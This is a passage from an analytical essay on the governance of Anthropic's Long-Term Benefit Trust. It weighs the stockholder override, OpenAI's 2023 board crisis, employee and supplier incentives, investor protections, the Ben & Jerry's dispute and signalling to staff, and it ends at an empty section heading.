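Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Matthews that he was sceptical of corporate governance because companies' incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours".

Mowshowitz welcomed the plan in his response to the profile. He took Clark's remark as good news, since founders who see the problem can plan for it. But he wasn't sure the trustees would really control the board, or that the board would really control the company. The trustees would need three directors to vote together, while the Amodeis already had two votes and needed only one more. He also asked what would happen in practice if Dario Amodei disagreed with the board about a system that might transform the world, and whether the trustees could act fast enough to matter.

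The numbers have changed since then, but his worry still applies. According to Vox, the Trust was due to take over Daniela Amodei's seat on the five-member board, but she stayed and the board grew to seven. With all seats filled, the stockholder-elected directors would be one vote short of a majority on either board, so they could win a vote by persuading a single Trust-elected director.

After the September announcement, a reader on an online forum called the stockholder override a reasonable compromise, but knew of no public information about how large the supermajority had to be. The reader tentatively believed that the Trust was good governance, partly out of trust in Anthropic and partly because some of the trustees would probably have refused to join a sham. These reasons are sensible, but they depend on the character of the people involved, and binding a company is meant to reduce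 that dependence.

### The crisis at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board oversaw the whole organisation and had no duty to increase investors' profits. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

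OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it depended on other people to keep the company running. Many employees owned shares, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that during the crisis outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy them and considered valuing the company's stock at zero. One such sale went through in February 2024, with Altman back in charge, and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft promised jobs to everyone who left. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that the company's work would nearly stop without Microsoft's servers.

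TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, published about two weeks later, described how companies that had built their products entirely on OpenAI's GPT-4 model were looking for an alternative. Anthropic was the obvious one, but the article asked whether anyone could trust its structure either.

Many commentators concluded that a board can have all the legal power it needs and still be unable to use it. Anthropic's investors and clients worried instead that a mission-minded board might wreck the company. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them this couldn't happen there. TIME reported in May 2024 that one of his reasons was that directors elected by the Trust owe duties to stockholders like any other directors, so they probably could not do anything so drastic. TIME inferred that the Trust would have "a limited influence",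 because its directors would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board.

This defence was awkward for a company that wanted to bind itself, because Israel's reassurance was roughly what critics of the Trust feared. But TIME's inference goes too far. A commenter in a later online discussion pointed out that duties and incentives differ. All the directors have the same duties, but those the trustees choose are likely to own far less stock than the chief executive, and the trustees can remove them. The duties also include the public benefit, so Trust-elected directors could lawfully dismiss a chief executive they considered reckless. It is less clear whether the staff, suppliers and customers would let the decision stand.

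### The argument that the Trust may be powerless

In May 2024, Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* that nothing Anthropic had published showed that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not said how many stockholders had to agree to override the trustees, and he suspected that a few large investors might be enough.

He added that stockholders might never need to use this power. If the trustees want to elect directors who will delay a dangerous model, but know that investors have the votes to replace them, they may choose more accommodating directors, and outsiders will see nothing unusual. An unused override therefore doesn't show whether the trustees are independent, feel threatened, or simply agree with the company's managers. Fried, who co-wrote the paper on Ben & Jerry's, considers this pressure an advantage and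 told Gioino that he expects trustees to "back off" from plans that investors really dislike.

Stein-Perlman also took the secrecy as evidence that the Trust's terms were weak. He said Anthropic knew what outsiders needed in order to judge the Trust and had chosen not to publish it. He could think of almost no other reason to withhold the information, especially a few percentages, than that weak terms would embarrass the company. He said he objected only to the secrecy, and he did not argue that the trustees should have as much power as possible. He accepted that someone might need to intervene if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately.

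### How much power counts as none?

One commenter on the post thought "powerless" was a huge overstatement, because a power can be limited by law and politics and still exist. The American president, for example, has power even though Congress can override a veto. By this commenter's definition, the Trust would be powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from doing its main job, such as by a simple majority vote, and the commenter put the chance of that below 5%. Another reader thought the chance that the Trust was powerless was probably above 10% but didn't define the word, so the two may not have disagreed much about the facts.

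Someone then asked whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Altman. The first commenter said it had not, because prediction markets had often put the chance of his quick return below 50% during the crisis. The commenter took this to mean that the dismissal might have lasted in slightly different circumstances. The other side replied that the odds reflected only what traders knew. Even if Microsoft and the staff were always going to win, traders who didn't know this would have given the board a chance.

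Neither argument settles the matter, but the Harvard chapter suggests that OpenAI's directors may have misread their staff because they were so removed from daily work. If so, directors who had prepared better, or whom employees knew and trusted, might have succeeded. A power that works only with good preparation is still worth having, but it depends more on what the trustees and their directors do before a crisis.

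A commenter who had worked on the subject raised a more general objection about the burden of proof. They thought that few boards are very effective, and that outsiders usually have trouble telling which ones are. In their view, a lack of evidence is no reason to raise a low estimate, so people are mistaken when they give a board the benefit of the doubt because it cannot easily prove itself in public. This seems right, and it applies even to a well-designed trust.

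### Why keep strong terms secret?

Another reply gave a reason for secrecy that Stein-Perlman had overlooked. After the events at OpenAI, Anthropic might have worried that the terms were too strong. Public debate about the trustees' power could have alarmed investors and staff who wanted predictable decisions. Stein-Perlman answered that major investors presumably knew the details already. He also noted that Anthropic sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence and said that some investors disliked it, which is odd behaviour for a company trying to hide the Trust's strength. But potential investors, clients and most employees would not have seen the contract, so concern about their reaction could still explain the secrecy.

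Secrecy is strong evidence of weak terms only if a company with strong terms would rarely keep them private. Suppose an observer initially thinks weak and strong terms are equally likely, and that a company with weak terms would hide them 95% of the time. If a company with strong terms would hide them only 10% of the time, secrecy raises the probability of weak terms to about 90%. If it would hide them 70% of the time, out of habit or to avoid alarming investors, the probability rises only to about 58%. Stein-Perlman's argument requires the rate for companies with strong terms to be near 10%, but private companies routinely keep such contracts confidential, so the real rate was probably much closer to 70%.

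### What later disclosures showed

Parts of the argument soon looked weaker. Amazon and Google turned out to have no votes, and the certificate of incorporation set high thresholds for changing the Trust's protections. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman wrote that his concerns "all still stand in some form", but he later called the thresholds "super reasonable". The protections he found in the certificate also seemed consistent with a company trying to give the Trust some real independence.

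His complaint about secrecy held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. An Anthropic employee had told him to expect more information about the company's governance, but Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for more than two years after his post. It published the agreement only as part of the share offering, which suggests that it did so because of securities law rather than criticism.

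Nobody can yet say whether the threat of an override has influenced the trustees. In the offering, the founders probably gained a veto that protects the trustees from outside investors, but self-binding is also meant to protect a mission from its founders' later choices.

### Drift caused by staff and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the override as a secondary problem. Hart and Zingales had written about "amoral drift" in listed companies, and Tallarita first applied the term to AI companies. The chapter argues that in these companies the main pressure comes from "superstakeholders", its word for employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. The process works roughly like this:

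1. An AI startup needs scarce researchers and a great deal of computing power but cannot afford to pay for them entirely in cash.
2. It pays partly in shares, which could become extremely valuable.
3. The new owners become more willing to take risks. Employees with only a salary usually prefer a stable company, since a failed gamble could cost them their jobs. Skilled AI researchers can easily find other work, so those with shares have much to gain from a gamble and less to lose.
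4. Unlike ordinary stockholders, these owners can bring the company to a halt by leaving or withdrawing their services.
5. Directors who put the mission ahead of profit must then give way or risk losing the whole company.

The chapter concludes that Anthropic may have been "solving for the wrong variable" when it designed the Trust to protect directors from stockholders' votes. The company's employees own shares, and Amazon and Google were investors as well as suppliers.

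The chapter also doubts that the trustees will become attached enough to the company's mission to resist. Research on companies owned by foundations suggests that these companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as virtual owners. The chapter considers it unlikely that the trustees will think this way, given their one-year terms and two early departures. But trustees can serve more than one term, and Neil Buddy Shah has served since 2023. Research on foundation-owned companies also suggests that some distance between a foundation's directors and the managers helps keep the managers from putting profit first, and short terms may help preserve that distance.

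The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one episode, and the chapter describes its account of that episode as speculative. OpenAI's employees may have been loyal to Altman for reasons other than money, or may have objected to how suddenly the board acted. Anthropic also depends less on any one supplier. By 2026 it had agreed to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none of them had as much leverage over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI. The prediction about employees is harder to dismiss, because their shares have risen greatly in value since the chapter appeared.

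### Changing how the company pays people

The chapter's main remedy is to link employees' shares to safety. Companies already use "performance share units", which deliver a variable number of shares after about three years. An AI company might promise a researcher 1,000 shares, raise the number to 1,300 if the company meets its safety goals, and cut it to 500 after a serious accident. The chapter suggests having an outside referee like the Trust judge the results. This would give the trustees some influence over employees, who are, according to the chapter, the people most likely to defeat them.

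Safety is hard to measure, and some dangers may appear only many years after a researcher has received the shares. Few people would accept a job whose pay stayed uncertain for that long. Employees whose income depended on a clean record would also have a reason not to report accidents, so the referee would need information from other sources.

Special kinds of debt might work better. A company could sell a bond that it wouldn't have to repay if it met its social goals, or take a low-interest loan that would turn into shares if it abandoned them. If a company with 900 shares had a loan that could turn into 100 more, breaking its promise would cut the existing owners' stake from 100% to 90%. The company could also use the borrowed money to pay staff in cash, which would create fewer superstakeholders.

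When the chapter appeared in 2025, the main obstacle was finding buyers, because private startups could not sell to the general public. A listed company can reach many more buyers, so the idea is more practical for Anthropic now. Even so, the chapter argues that no private arrangement is likely to be enough, because employees and investors who don't share the concern about AI can always go to a less careful company. It therefore recommends that citizens who consider the danger serious not leave it to companies.

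### Comparison with the scaling policy

The June 2026 essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the Trust with Anthropic's other attempt to bind itself, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Supporters of the policy often compared it to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them. The original policy implied that Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but it also allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

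In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. The company was worth about $4 billion when it adopted the policy and $380 billion when it dropped the commitment. The essay argues that Anthropic could no longer afford to pause because its investors expected growth. It also cites a prediction market in which the odds that the policy would ever lead to a pause fell from about 33% to about 2%. GovAI, a research organisation, largely accepted Anthropic's explanation that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful competitors.

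Both accounts fit the facts, which is a general problem with self-binding. When someone drops an earlier promise, outsiders often cannot tell whether they gave in to temptation or learned that the promise was a mistake. An independent body that must agree to the change and explains its reasons can help outsiders judge. The trustees could not do this for the scaling policy, because the board only had to consult them.

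The Trust is harder to undo than the policy was, because the founders cannot end it without the support of the trustees or a large majority of stockholders, whereas Anthropic's leaders and board could rewrite the policy themselves. A defender of the Trust in an online discussion trusted the current leaders but wanted a binding mechanism for when new people were in charge and more money was at stake.

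However, the policy had at least implied what the company would do in a particular situation. The Trust settles only who chooses most of the directors, and those directors can cite the mission to justify either a quick launch or a delay. The Trust therefore binds Anthropic to a way of making decisions much more than to any particular decision. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that the company's filing left it "wiggle room".

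Anthropic has since given the trustees more power under its scaling policy. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, version 3.2 lets them demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and entitles them to regular briefings. This makes them somewhat less dependent on Anthropic's staff for information. The essay objects that these powers concern existing models and do not let the trustees decide whether Anthropic should train the next one.

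### Proposals to strengthen the Trust

Stein-Perlman made two modest requests of Anthropic. He wanted it to publish the trust agreement and to promise to announce any major change to the Trust. He suggested that if the company had good reasons to keep the agreement private, it could let an independent person read it and report any serious concerns. The offering has met the first request. The promise still matters, because a published agreement is a poor guide if the parties can amend it without saying so.

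A critic in another online discussion went further. This critic considered Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build AI as capable as people, but gave the credit to its executives and not to the Trust. The main suggestions were:

- The Trust should have its own full-time staff. Ideally, these would include a safety researcher who reports regularly to the trustees and owns no shares.
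- At least one trustee with technical expertise should work full-time, and spend much of that time talking to employees and outside experts.
- The trustees should choose new directors without telling the company's leaders anything until they have decided.
- Dario Amodei should tell employees that he would not manoeuvre aggressively against the board or the trustees if they tried to remove him, and that employees should not do so either.

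A defender who had spent about a decade serving on nonprofit boards and on committees that appoint them replied that critics of AI companies rarely understand how boards normally work, or why experienced people design them that way. The critic answered that a normal board is not good enough, because ordinary boards do much less than the Trust would have to do if AI became as powerful as Anthropic expects. Experience with ordinary boards is only a limited guide to whether a few part-time trustees could oversee a company when they might have to restrain its technology against the wishes of nearly everyone involved.

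Independent staff would probably be the easiest improvement, since the trustees can already ask the company for resources. Choosing directors in secret would have a bigger drawback, because the trustees would lose the advice of the people who know the company best, and the critic was not sure about recommending it. Anthropic has since moved the other way by allowing employees to vote on the trustees' choice for one seat.

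Another commenter instead proposed giving each stockholder votes equal to the square root of their shares. A company with 10,000 shares would have 100 votes, while a hundred employees with 100 shares each would have 1,000 votes in total. That would make it harder for a few large investors to override the trustees, though it would also strengthen the employees whom the Harvard chapter worries about. A large investor could get around the rule by dividing its 10,000 shares among a hundred shell companies, which would also give it 1,000 votes. The commenter suggested that shares could lose their votes when they were transferred, but recognized that this might cause problems if Anthropic went public.

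The promise from Amodei is the only one of these ideas that directly addresses what defeated OpenAI's board. Much of a chief executive's strength in such a dispute comes from the staff's loyalty. Employees would find it harder to justify a revolt on Amodei's behalf if they had heard him promise not to use that loyalty. He could break the promise, and if he made it only inside the company, outsiders would not know about it. The critic doubted that he had already made it but allowed that he might have. A public promise would be stronger because breaking it would do him more harm and the trustees would know about it before a crisis.

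## Was the design meant to reassure investors?

When Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, it also gave investors several protections against the trustees. The override is the best known, and some of the others mattered less than they seem to at first.

### The investors' seat and other protections

When Anthropic created the Trust's special stock, it also created a board seat for its Series C and later investors. It said this would keep investors' perspectives "directly represented on the board into the future". Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, which led the Series C round, still held the seat in October 2026.

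One director cannot decide much alone, but Fried and Reiter found a clause in the certificate that makes the seat more important. Certain decisions, listed in a private contract with investors, may need the support of either the director elected by the preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the directors in office. Four directors out of seven are 57%, so the Trust's four could not pass such a decision without Razavi or one of the Amodeis. On a five-seat board, three directors would be 60%, also too few. The lawyers may well have picked 61% with a Trust-elected majority in mind.

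This clause would not have done much to ease investors' most obvious worry, that the Trust's directors might hold back a profitable model, because those directors would only have to vote no. Razavi also could not block a decision that the Trust's four directors and one of the Amodeis supported.

The phase-in also gave investors some comfort, because the trustees could at first elect only one of five directors. But the more money investors put in, the sooner the trustees could elect a majority. A company that designed the phase-in mainly to reassure investors would more likely have delayed that majority as investment grew.

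Anthropic's statement that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy is easier to read as a message to investors. The Series C investors had already paid by then, but Anthropic had far more money to raise, including $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. The company gave up little by making the statement, since it did not bind the trustees. Customers and staff would have welcomed it just as much, so it is weak evidence about whom Anthropic had in mind.

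The investors no longer have their own seat. Since the November 2026 offering, the founders' votes normally decide who fills the three seats that the Trust does not control.

### Investors who disliked the Trust

In the debate over his 2024 post, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic itself had said some investors disliked the Trust. This report is second-hand, and it is unclear who the investors were or what they objected to. The claim also flattered Anthropic, because a trust that annoys investors sounds like one with real power. Still, a company trying mainly to reassure investors would have had little reason to say that some were unhappy.

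Dario Amodei has also said that the Trust could remove him through its power over most of the board, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. Some investors may like that someone can dismiss a founder, but they would normally want that power for themselves.

### Why did investors accept it?

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Weiss compares Anthropic and OpenAI with ordinary startups. "Aligned structuring" is his term for dividing a startup's votes and profits in a way meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. The table compares the usual terms of venture finance with Anthropic's terms before it went public.

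| | Usual terms | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Founders control it at first, then share it with investors, who may later hold a majority | Outsiders with no financial stake gradually gain the right to elect a majority |
| Tie-breaking directors | Founders and investors often choose them together | The Trust's directors hold the balance, and neither side chooses them |
| Profits | No upper limit | No upper limit |
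| Legal form | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Delaware public benefit corporation |

Venture investors have good reasons to want control. Founders know much more than investors about whether a new technology works, and a seat on the board lets investors find out before they commit more money. Vetoes protect them from founders who make bad deals or favour their friends. Investors also want a say in when the company is sold, so that nobody can sell it too cheaply. Weiss expects investors who lose such rights to ask for something in return, such as a lower price per share.

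Anthropic kept closer to the usual financial terms and did not cap investors' profits. OpenAI had limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in, and reportedly set lower limits for later ones. Venture funds depend on a few enormous successes to make up for many failures. If a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 startups and 19 fail, a return of 100 times on the last one turns the fund's $100 million into $500 million. With a limit of ten times, the fund would get back only $50 million and lose half its money. Such a fund might well value unlimited profits more than another seat on the board.

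The public benefit form was a smaller departure, but still unusual. Weiss cites a study that counted 707 investments in such companies between 2013 and 2019, out of about 50,000 venture capital investments overall. In the Stanford talk transcribed by STVP, the speaker from Anthropic said the form would offer some protection from stockholder lawsuits if the company held back a future "Claude 7" over doubts about its safety. Weiss thinks this protection adds little, partly because venture investors rarely sue the companies they back, for fear of harming their reputations.

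He argues that investors accepted the Trust mainly because they badly wanted to invest. Anthropic raised $124 million in its Series A round, when the median for such rounds was $11 million. It raised $580 million in its Series B, against a median of $23 million, and $450 million in its Series C, against $25 million. Founders who can raise that much can insist on terms that investors would refuse from almost anyone else.

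The early investors may not have needed much persuading. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the Series A, and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led the Series B. Both were known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic added the investors' seat in the round led by Spark Capital, a more conventional investor. This timing fits the view that the seat was a concession to new investors who cared more about returns, though a seat for the lead investor is standard practice.

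Weiss also argues that investors can influence a company without formal control, because the company will need more of their money. Suppose a product would do society 5 units of good as it stands, or 15 with a safety feature that makes it less profitable. An investor threatens to stop all funding unless the company releases the product at once. If the company closed, the product would do no good, so even a director who cared only about society would release it without the feature. The threat would fail if the product did more harm than good without the feature, because closing the company would then be better for society.

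Investors with this kind of leverage can safely give up some votes. But the example assumes the company has no other source of money, whereas Anthropic had many willing investors. Their interest let the founders insist on a Trust and made it harder for any one investor to threaten them.

If Weiss is right, the investments do not show that the design reassured investors. They may have disliked the Trust and invested anyway, which would fit what Stein-Perlman reported.

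### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter make the fullest argument that investors should want a way to remove the trustees. They describe self-appointed mission guardians, their term for people like the trustees, as "agents without principals" because such guardians answer only to themselves. Critics usually fear that these people will do too little and give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter, using an ice cream company as their main example, worry that they may also do too much.

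When Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it secured the deal by letting the company keep a separate board of eleven directors. Nine of them chose their own colleagues and successors, and Unilever picked the other two. Unilever controlled finance and operations, while the board looked after the brand and the company's social mission. The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In 2008 the board objected to a plan to close a factory in Vermont, and by its own account Unilever gave way.

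On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. The independent directors did not want the ice cream sold in Israeli-occupied territory. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law barred companies that sold in Israel from refusing to sell in the settlements, so the directors could achieve their aim only by leaving Israel. Unilever had objected to the decision and said publicly that it was staying in Israel.

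At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of its roughly $150 billion market value. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

Neither figure measures what the boycott cost Unilever. The company published disappointing results around the same time, and a headline that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to commodity prices. The chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but the Reuters headline they cite mentions a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK. The dispute clearly hurt Unilever, but nobody has separated its effect from the company's other troubles.

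In June 2022 Unilever settled the Israeli licensee's lawsuit by giving him the right to make and sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the occupied territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. He had previously depended on a licence that the directors could decline to renew, so the result was the opposite of what they wanted.

The directors won some concessions by suing Unilever. In December 2022 it agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and later to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The two sides soon went back to court over whether Unilever was keeping these promises.

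Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company in 2025. The new owner set a nine-year term limit that forced out the chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Directors who had seemed impossible to remove were gone by early 2026, though only after more than four years of conflict. Former directors have challenged the changes in court.

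Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried acted as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute their paper covers.

### Why guardians might harm both sides

Fried and Reiter call this result "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and also defeated their own purpose. They think it happened because two ordinary restraints were missing. Investors could not dismiss the directors, and nobody could reward them for doing well, since a social mission has no agreed measure of success comparable to a business's profit. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors either overestimated their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

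The case also suggests a more practical cause. Unilever still controlled the assets and staff, so when the directors pushed it too far, it got around them. OpenAI's directors had the same problem when they dismissed Sam Altman, despite their much wider legal powers. Fried and Reiter count that episode as double trouble too, because some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left.

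They consider Anthropic's trustees less dangerous to investors than their counterparts at OpenAI. The trustees' legal purpose includes stockholders' returns, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore profit in matters of safety and security. OpenAI's foundation can also veto major transactions, while Anthropic only has to give the Trust five days' notice of them. They consider the override the most important difference.

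### An override that works without being used

Like Stein-Perlman, Fried and Reiter expect the override to work mainly as a threat, so stockholders may never have to vote. Fried and Reiter therefore describe Anthropic's trustees as "only partly insulated" from investors.

They do not think the threat of a stockholder override would stop trustees from acting when humanity was really in danger. Most stockholders would probably not object strongly in that case, and any who did would risk public criticism or government intervention. They expect stockholders to use the override only against trustees who seem unreasonable.

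This assumes that people can tell a reasonable precaution from an unreasonable one at the time. Suppose the trustees' directors delay a model because it has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The delay could be well worth its cost, but in 98 cases out of 100 the disaster would not have happened anyway, and stockholders would see only the lost revenue. Trustees who expect that reaction may decide not to support such delays. Fried and Reiter accept that the override makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

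Investors also probably could not have used the override by themselves. Fried and Reiter estimated that each of the seven founders owned slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, or about 13% between them. An override reportedly needs 85% of the votes, so holders of just over 15% could block one. Amazon's and Google's shares had no votes, so the founders' share of the votes was larger than their share of the company. If at least 15% of all shares were non-voting, the founders together could have blocked an override. The other route in the 2024 certificate, with separate votes for each group, also needed the founders' approval.

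Investors therefore probably needed help from some of the founders even before the offering gave the founders more votes. Fried and Reiter recognise in a footnote that founders willing to give up profit could make the override harder or even impossible to use. That weakens their explanation, because an override that depends on the founders is much less reassuring to investors than one they control. The override would still have been useful if the trustees had fallen out with both the founders and the investors.

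Fried told Gioino that nobody has yet tested the arrangement under pressure. He also said it has a drawback even when it works as intended, because managers and investors need the agreement of the Trust or its directors as well as each other's. He said that this "can throw sand in the gears" in a fast-moving business.

### How much can three companies show?

Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis. The override is one possible reason, but so are the company's youth, the people involved and the fact that its trustees do not sit on the board. Weiss refused to judge this kind of structure by how OpenAI and Anthropic had fared, because two companies were too few to separate the structure's effects from those of other factors. Adding an ice cream company as a third case does little to solve that problem,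 especially since it is in a different industry.

By a rough calculation, it would be unsurprising that Anthropic has not yet had a major crisis even if the override had no effect. Ben & Jerry's had guardians of this kind for about 25 years, and OpenAI has had them for nearly eight, with one major crisis each. That is about one crisis every 16 years. At that rate, a company would have about an 80% chance of getting through its first three and a half years without one, which is how long the Trust has existed.

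The number three also depends on which companies Fried and Reiter count. They leave out Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors. They also leave out companies such as Hershey, which a trust controls, and Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, because both bodies fund their charitable work from company profits and so mostly share investors' interests. That is a fair reason to exclude them, since Anthropic's Trust receives no dividends, but it limits the argument to companies where a serious conflict was likely from the start.

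Another possible explanation for the Ben & Jerry's dispute is that directors went beyond their mission. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the company's listed priorities were matters such as sustainability, charity and ingredients, and that its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". If so, clearer limits might have prevented the dispute without any override. But that would do little to reassure Anthropic's investors, because "the long-term benefit of humanity" is far broader than anything on Ben & Jerry's list.

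Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will install guardians whom investors cannot remove. Gioino adds that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to found their own companies, did not adopt such a structure. But Weiss notes that Sutskever's company says its safety work is insulated from short-term commercial pressure, which Weiss thinks may point to a similar arrangement.

### Reassurance as the price of having a Trust

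Even if the override reassured investors, that would not prove that Anthropic created it for this purpose. Fried and Reiter write only that the risk of double trouble "can explain" the override. They thank John Morley and Noah Feldman, who helped design the Trust, for comments on the paper, but do not cite either as confirming the motive. Anthropic itself explained the override by saying that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting.

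The dates do not show whether the Ben & Jerry's dispute influenced the design. Anthropic announced its Series A round on 28 May 2021, about seven weeks before the Ben & Jerry's announcement, and the documents for that round already included the committee that became the Trust. The founders therefore had the idea of an outside body before the dispute became public. They may have added the override later, with Ben & Jerry's in mind, but Anthropic did not mention the company when it announced the Trust.

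The founders could also have wanted to bind Anthropic and still needed investors' money to build it. If investors would not accept trustees whom nobody could remove, the founders had to choose between a Trust with an override and no Trust. The override would then have been a concession to investors, and better evidence of what investors wanted than of why the founders wanted trustees.

The 2026 offering partly tests this idea. Anthropic was by then in a much stronger position, and outside investors lost their guaranteed seat and probably any remaining chance of overriding the trustees without the founders. This is what we would expect if these protections had been concessions. But Anthropic does not seem to have abolished the override itself. It may have kept the override because existing stockholders had to approve the new structure, or because it still thought the Trust might need correcting.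 The founders also had their own reason to keep it, since they now held most of the votes needed to use it.

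## Was the Trust a signal to staff and policymakers?

Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor the article by Morley and colleagues says the company hoped to impress recruits or government officials. The idea that the Trust was a signal to them is therefore an inference from what Anthropic gave up to create it and how the company's leaders later talked about it.

### What makes a signal credible

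Any AI company can say it cares about safety, so an action is better evidence if a company that didn't care would lose too much by copying it. In an October 2023 report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defined costly signals as statements or actions whose sender would lose political standing, reputation or money by backing down.

Suppose a reputation for safety benefits a company by 10 units, because it makes hiring easier and officials friendlier. A sincere company might lose 4 units by creating a trust strong enough to stop a launch, since the trustees would usually agree with its leaders. An insincere company might lose 15, because the trustees would often oppose its plans. Only the sincere company gains overall by creating a strong trust, so people who see one can infer that the company is sincere.

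Staff and policymakers also have to be able to tell a strong trust from a weak one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes a similar point, that outsiders can verify a technology company's behaviour only if it sends the right kinds of signals. If nobody can read the terms, an insincere company can give up perhaps 1 unit to create a trust that stockholders can easily overrule, and gain the same reputation as a company with a strong trust. The risk of exposure might still deter it. If it would lose 30 units by being exposed, the imitation stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 30%.

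Anthropic's audience was in roughly this position after September 2023. The company had announced the trustees' powers, but outsiders didn't learn the voting thresholds in the certificate for another nine months, and they couldn't read the trust agreement for about three years. In the meantime, after Jay Kreps joined the board, Anthropic began listing its directors and trustees on its main company page, where anyone could see the vacancies.

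Secrecy changes the sincere company's calculation too. If nobody can tell a strong trust from a weak one, a company that wants only the reputation has no reason to choose a strong trust, which costs 4 units, over a weak one, which costs 1. Yet Anthropic's certificate turned out to protect the Trust fairly well, even though few people could see those protections. This suggests that the founders wanted more from the Trust than a good reputation. They may have expected outsiders to read the terms eventually, though, since Delaware gives anyone a copy of the certificate and a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose a great deal.

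CSET also separates costs that a sender bears at the start from those it bears in instalments. Anthropic's legal work and year-long search for trustees were up-front costs, and small ones for a company raising hundreds of millions of dollars. The larger cost was giving up control of the board, which Anthropic did one seat at a time. It had given up no seats when it announced the Trust, and the trustees were slow to appoint directors, which postponed most of the cost until 2026.

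### What recruits and employees heard

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described the Trust to a Stanford audience in a clip that STVP dates to February 2024, three months after the crisis at OpenAI. Asked what Anthropic owed its investors, given its mission, she said that people now asked this a lot. She began with the public benefit form, then described the trustees as people with no financial interest who elect "a percentage of board seats", and went on to the scaling policy. She did not mention the override. Her answer may have helped with recruitment, since Anthropic might hire Stanford students, but she was answering a question about investors.

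The clearest sign that the Trust matters to staff comes from an Anthropic employee who joined an online discussion in the second half of 2025. The employee had written down conditions for leaving the company, some before joining and others when subjects such as the Trust came up. One was Anthropic abolishing the Trust without a good replacement. Others were a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy, misleading the public about that policy, and losing trust in the leaders' integrity. The employee had also resolved not to treat pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

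This employee trusted the current leaders but wanted the Trust as a safeguard in case others replaced them. An outside critic in the same discussion based their trust in the company on its leaders alone, partly because of personal connections and private knowledge. If those leaders left, the critic would have little reason to keep trusting the company, but the employee would still have the Trust. A signal like the Trust is more useful to recruits who don't know the leaders than to people who do.

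One employee is weak evidence about the rest of the staff. But if many employees felt the same way, the signal would be more credible, because Anthropic would lose people by abolishing the Trust, and CSET's definition requires that kind of loss. Staff could then protect the trustees, although employees with valuable shares may also be the most likely to resist the trustees.

The weakness of such a condition is that the Trust could decline without anyone abolishing it. Seats could stay empty, or the trustees could defer to the managers when choosing directors. The critic believed that something like this was already happening. The employee replied that the claim that Anthropic's leaders controlled board appointments was simply false. The critic accepted that the leaders lacked formal control, but had meant their influence in practice.

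The scaling policy shows how difficult it can be to apply such a condition. After Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, another participant asked the employee why the revision didn't count as a wilful violation, and what would. If changes made through the proper procedure never count, the condition gives little protection when a promise becomes hard to keep. The same would be true of the Trust, whose terms the trustees and stockholders can lawfully amend.

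Anthropic also had to reassure investors, who wanted to hear nearly the opposite of what safety-minded staff did. The critic guessed that Anthropic had sought out the 2024 TIME article that called the trustees' influence limited, and objected that Anthropic had not corrected it. The critic thought the article could itself weaken the Trust, because an institution's power depends partly on what people believe about it. CSET calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signaling" and warns that the signals can contradict each other.

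### What policymakers heard

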